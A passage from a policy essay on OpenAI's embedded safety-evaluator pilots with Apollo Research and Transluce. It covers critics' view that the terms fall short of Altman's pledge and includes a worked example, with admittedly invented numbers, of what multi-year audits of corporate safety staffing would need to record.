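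Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several researchers said OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Clear rules may protect staff from disputes like the one that led to Korbak losing his job. But an employee who wants to report that managers have stopped supporting safety work would have to do it with the managers' knowledge. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen.

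In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz, who quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but left out the promise. A looser public agreement can thus give a company cover for retreating from its own stricter promise.

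Both companies choose their evaluators, so an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess, which helps, but they would still have an interest in being chosen again. The arrangements reported so far let evaluators look and publish, while managers still decide what to do about a finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if they don't influence those decisions. The railroads' peer review teams had the same problem with any repair that needed a senior manager's approval.

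### One hundred engineers, two years later

A worked example can show what evaluators would need to record. It is an inference from the industrial evidence, and the numbers are invented.

After an incident, a company moves 100 engineers to safety work and lists 240 weaknesses. They repair 40 a month while 10 new ones appear, so they clear the list in eight months. After that, 25 engineers can keep up with new weaknesses. The table shows how many weaknesses would remain under three staffing decisions.

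| Engineers on safety work | Open after 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for eight months, then 25 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 for eight months, then none | 150 | 40 | 160 |
| 100 for three months, then 10 | 150 | 204 | 276 |

After three months, all three companies look equally committed. A year later, a critic could accuse the company with 25 engineers of cutting its safety staff by three-quarters, although it has finished the work and kept enough people to keep up with it. The company that sent everyone back after eight months also finished its original list, so an auditor who checked only that list would give it full marks. The last company ends with more weaknesses than it started with.

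Real weaknesses differ in seriousness, and nobody knows in advance how fast new ones will appear, so an auditor would need more than a count of them.

| Visit | What to record | Evidence of completed work | Evidence of lost commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Hours by task; compute requested and received; a dated list of weaknesses; written conditions for returning to old jobs | Most hours go to the list; engineers return only after passing a stated test | Engineers still do product work; managers have set a return date but no test |
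| 12 months | Why each engineer went back; retests by people who did not make the repairs; requests that managers refused | Repairs pass; enough staff remain for new weaknesses | Engineers left during a product deadline; managers closed items without a retest |
| 24 months | Break-in attempts on the current systems; waiting times for repairs; what happened to staff who raised concerns | Defences hold against newer models; new managers still fund the work | Old weaknesses return; proposals wait longer; staff have stopped reporting |

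The auditor should spend the same number of hours looking for weaknesses at each visit, or divide the number found by the hours spent. Otherwise a company could appear safer just because people had stopped looking. The list of refused requests matters because a team can keep all its engineers but lose the compute or authority they need to do their work. Private interviews with people who have left the team would help show whether they left because the work was done.

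The original list should stay fixed, and new weaknesses should go on a separate one. If managers can reclassify old items as unimportant, they can finish the work without repairing anything. They may sometimes be right to reclassify an item, for example when the company has retired the system concerned, so each change needs a date and a reason.

OpenAI's four-month pilots with Apollo and Transluce are too short for this kind of audit. They would cover only the first visit, when an auditor could not tell the three companies in the example apart. The company would have to agree to all three visits at the start, while the incident was still fresh, and give the auditor the right to return even if the company's managers had changed.
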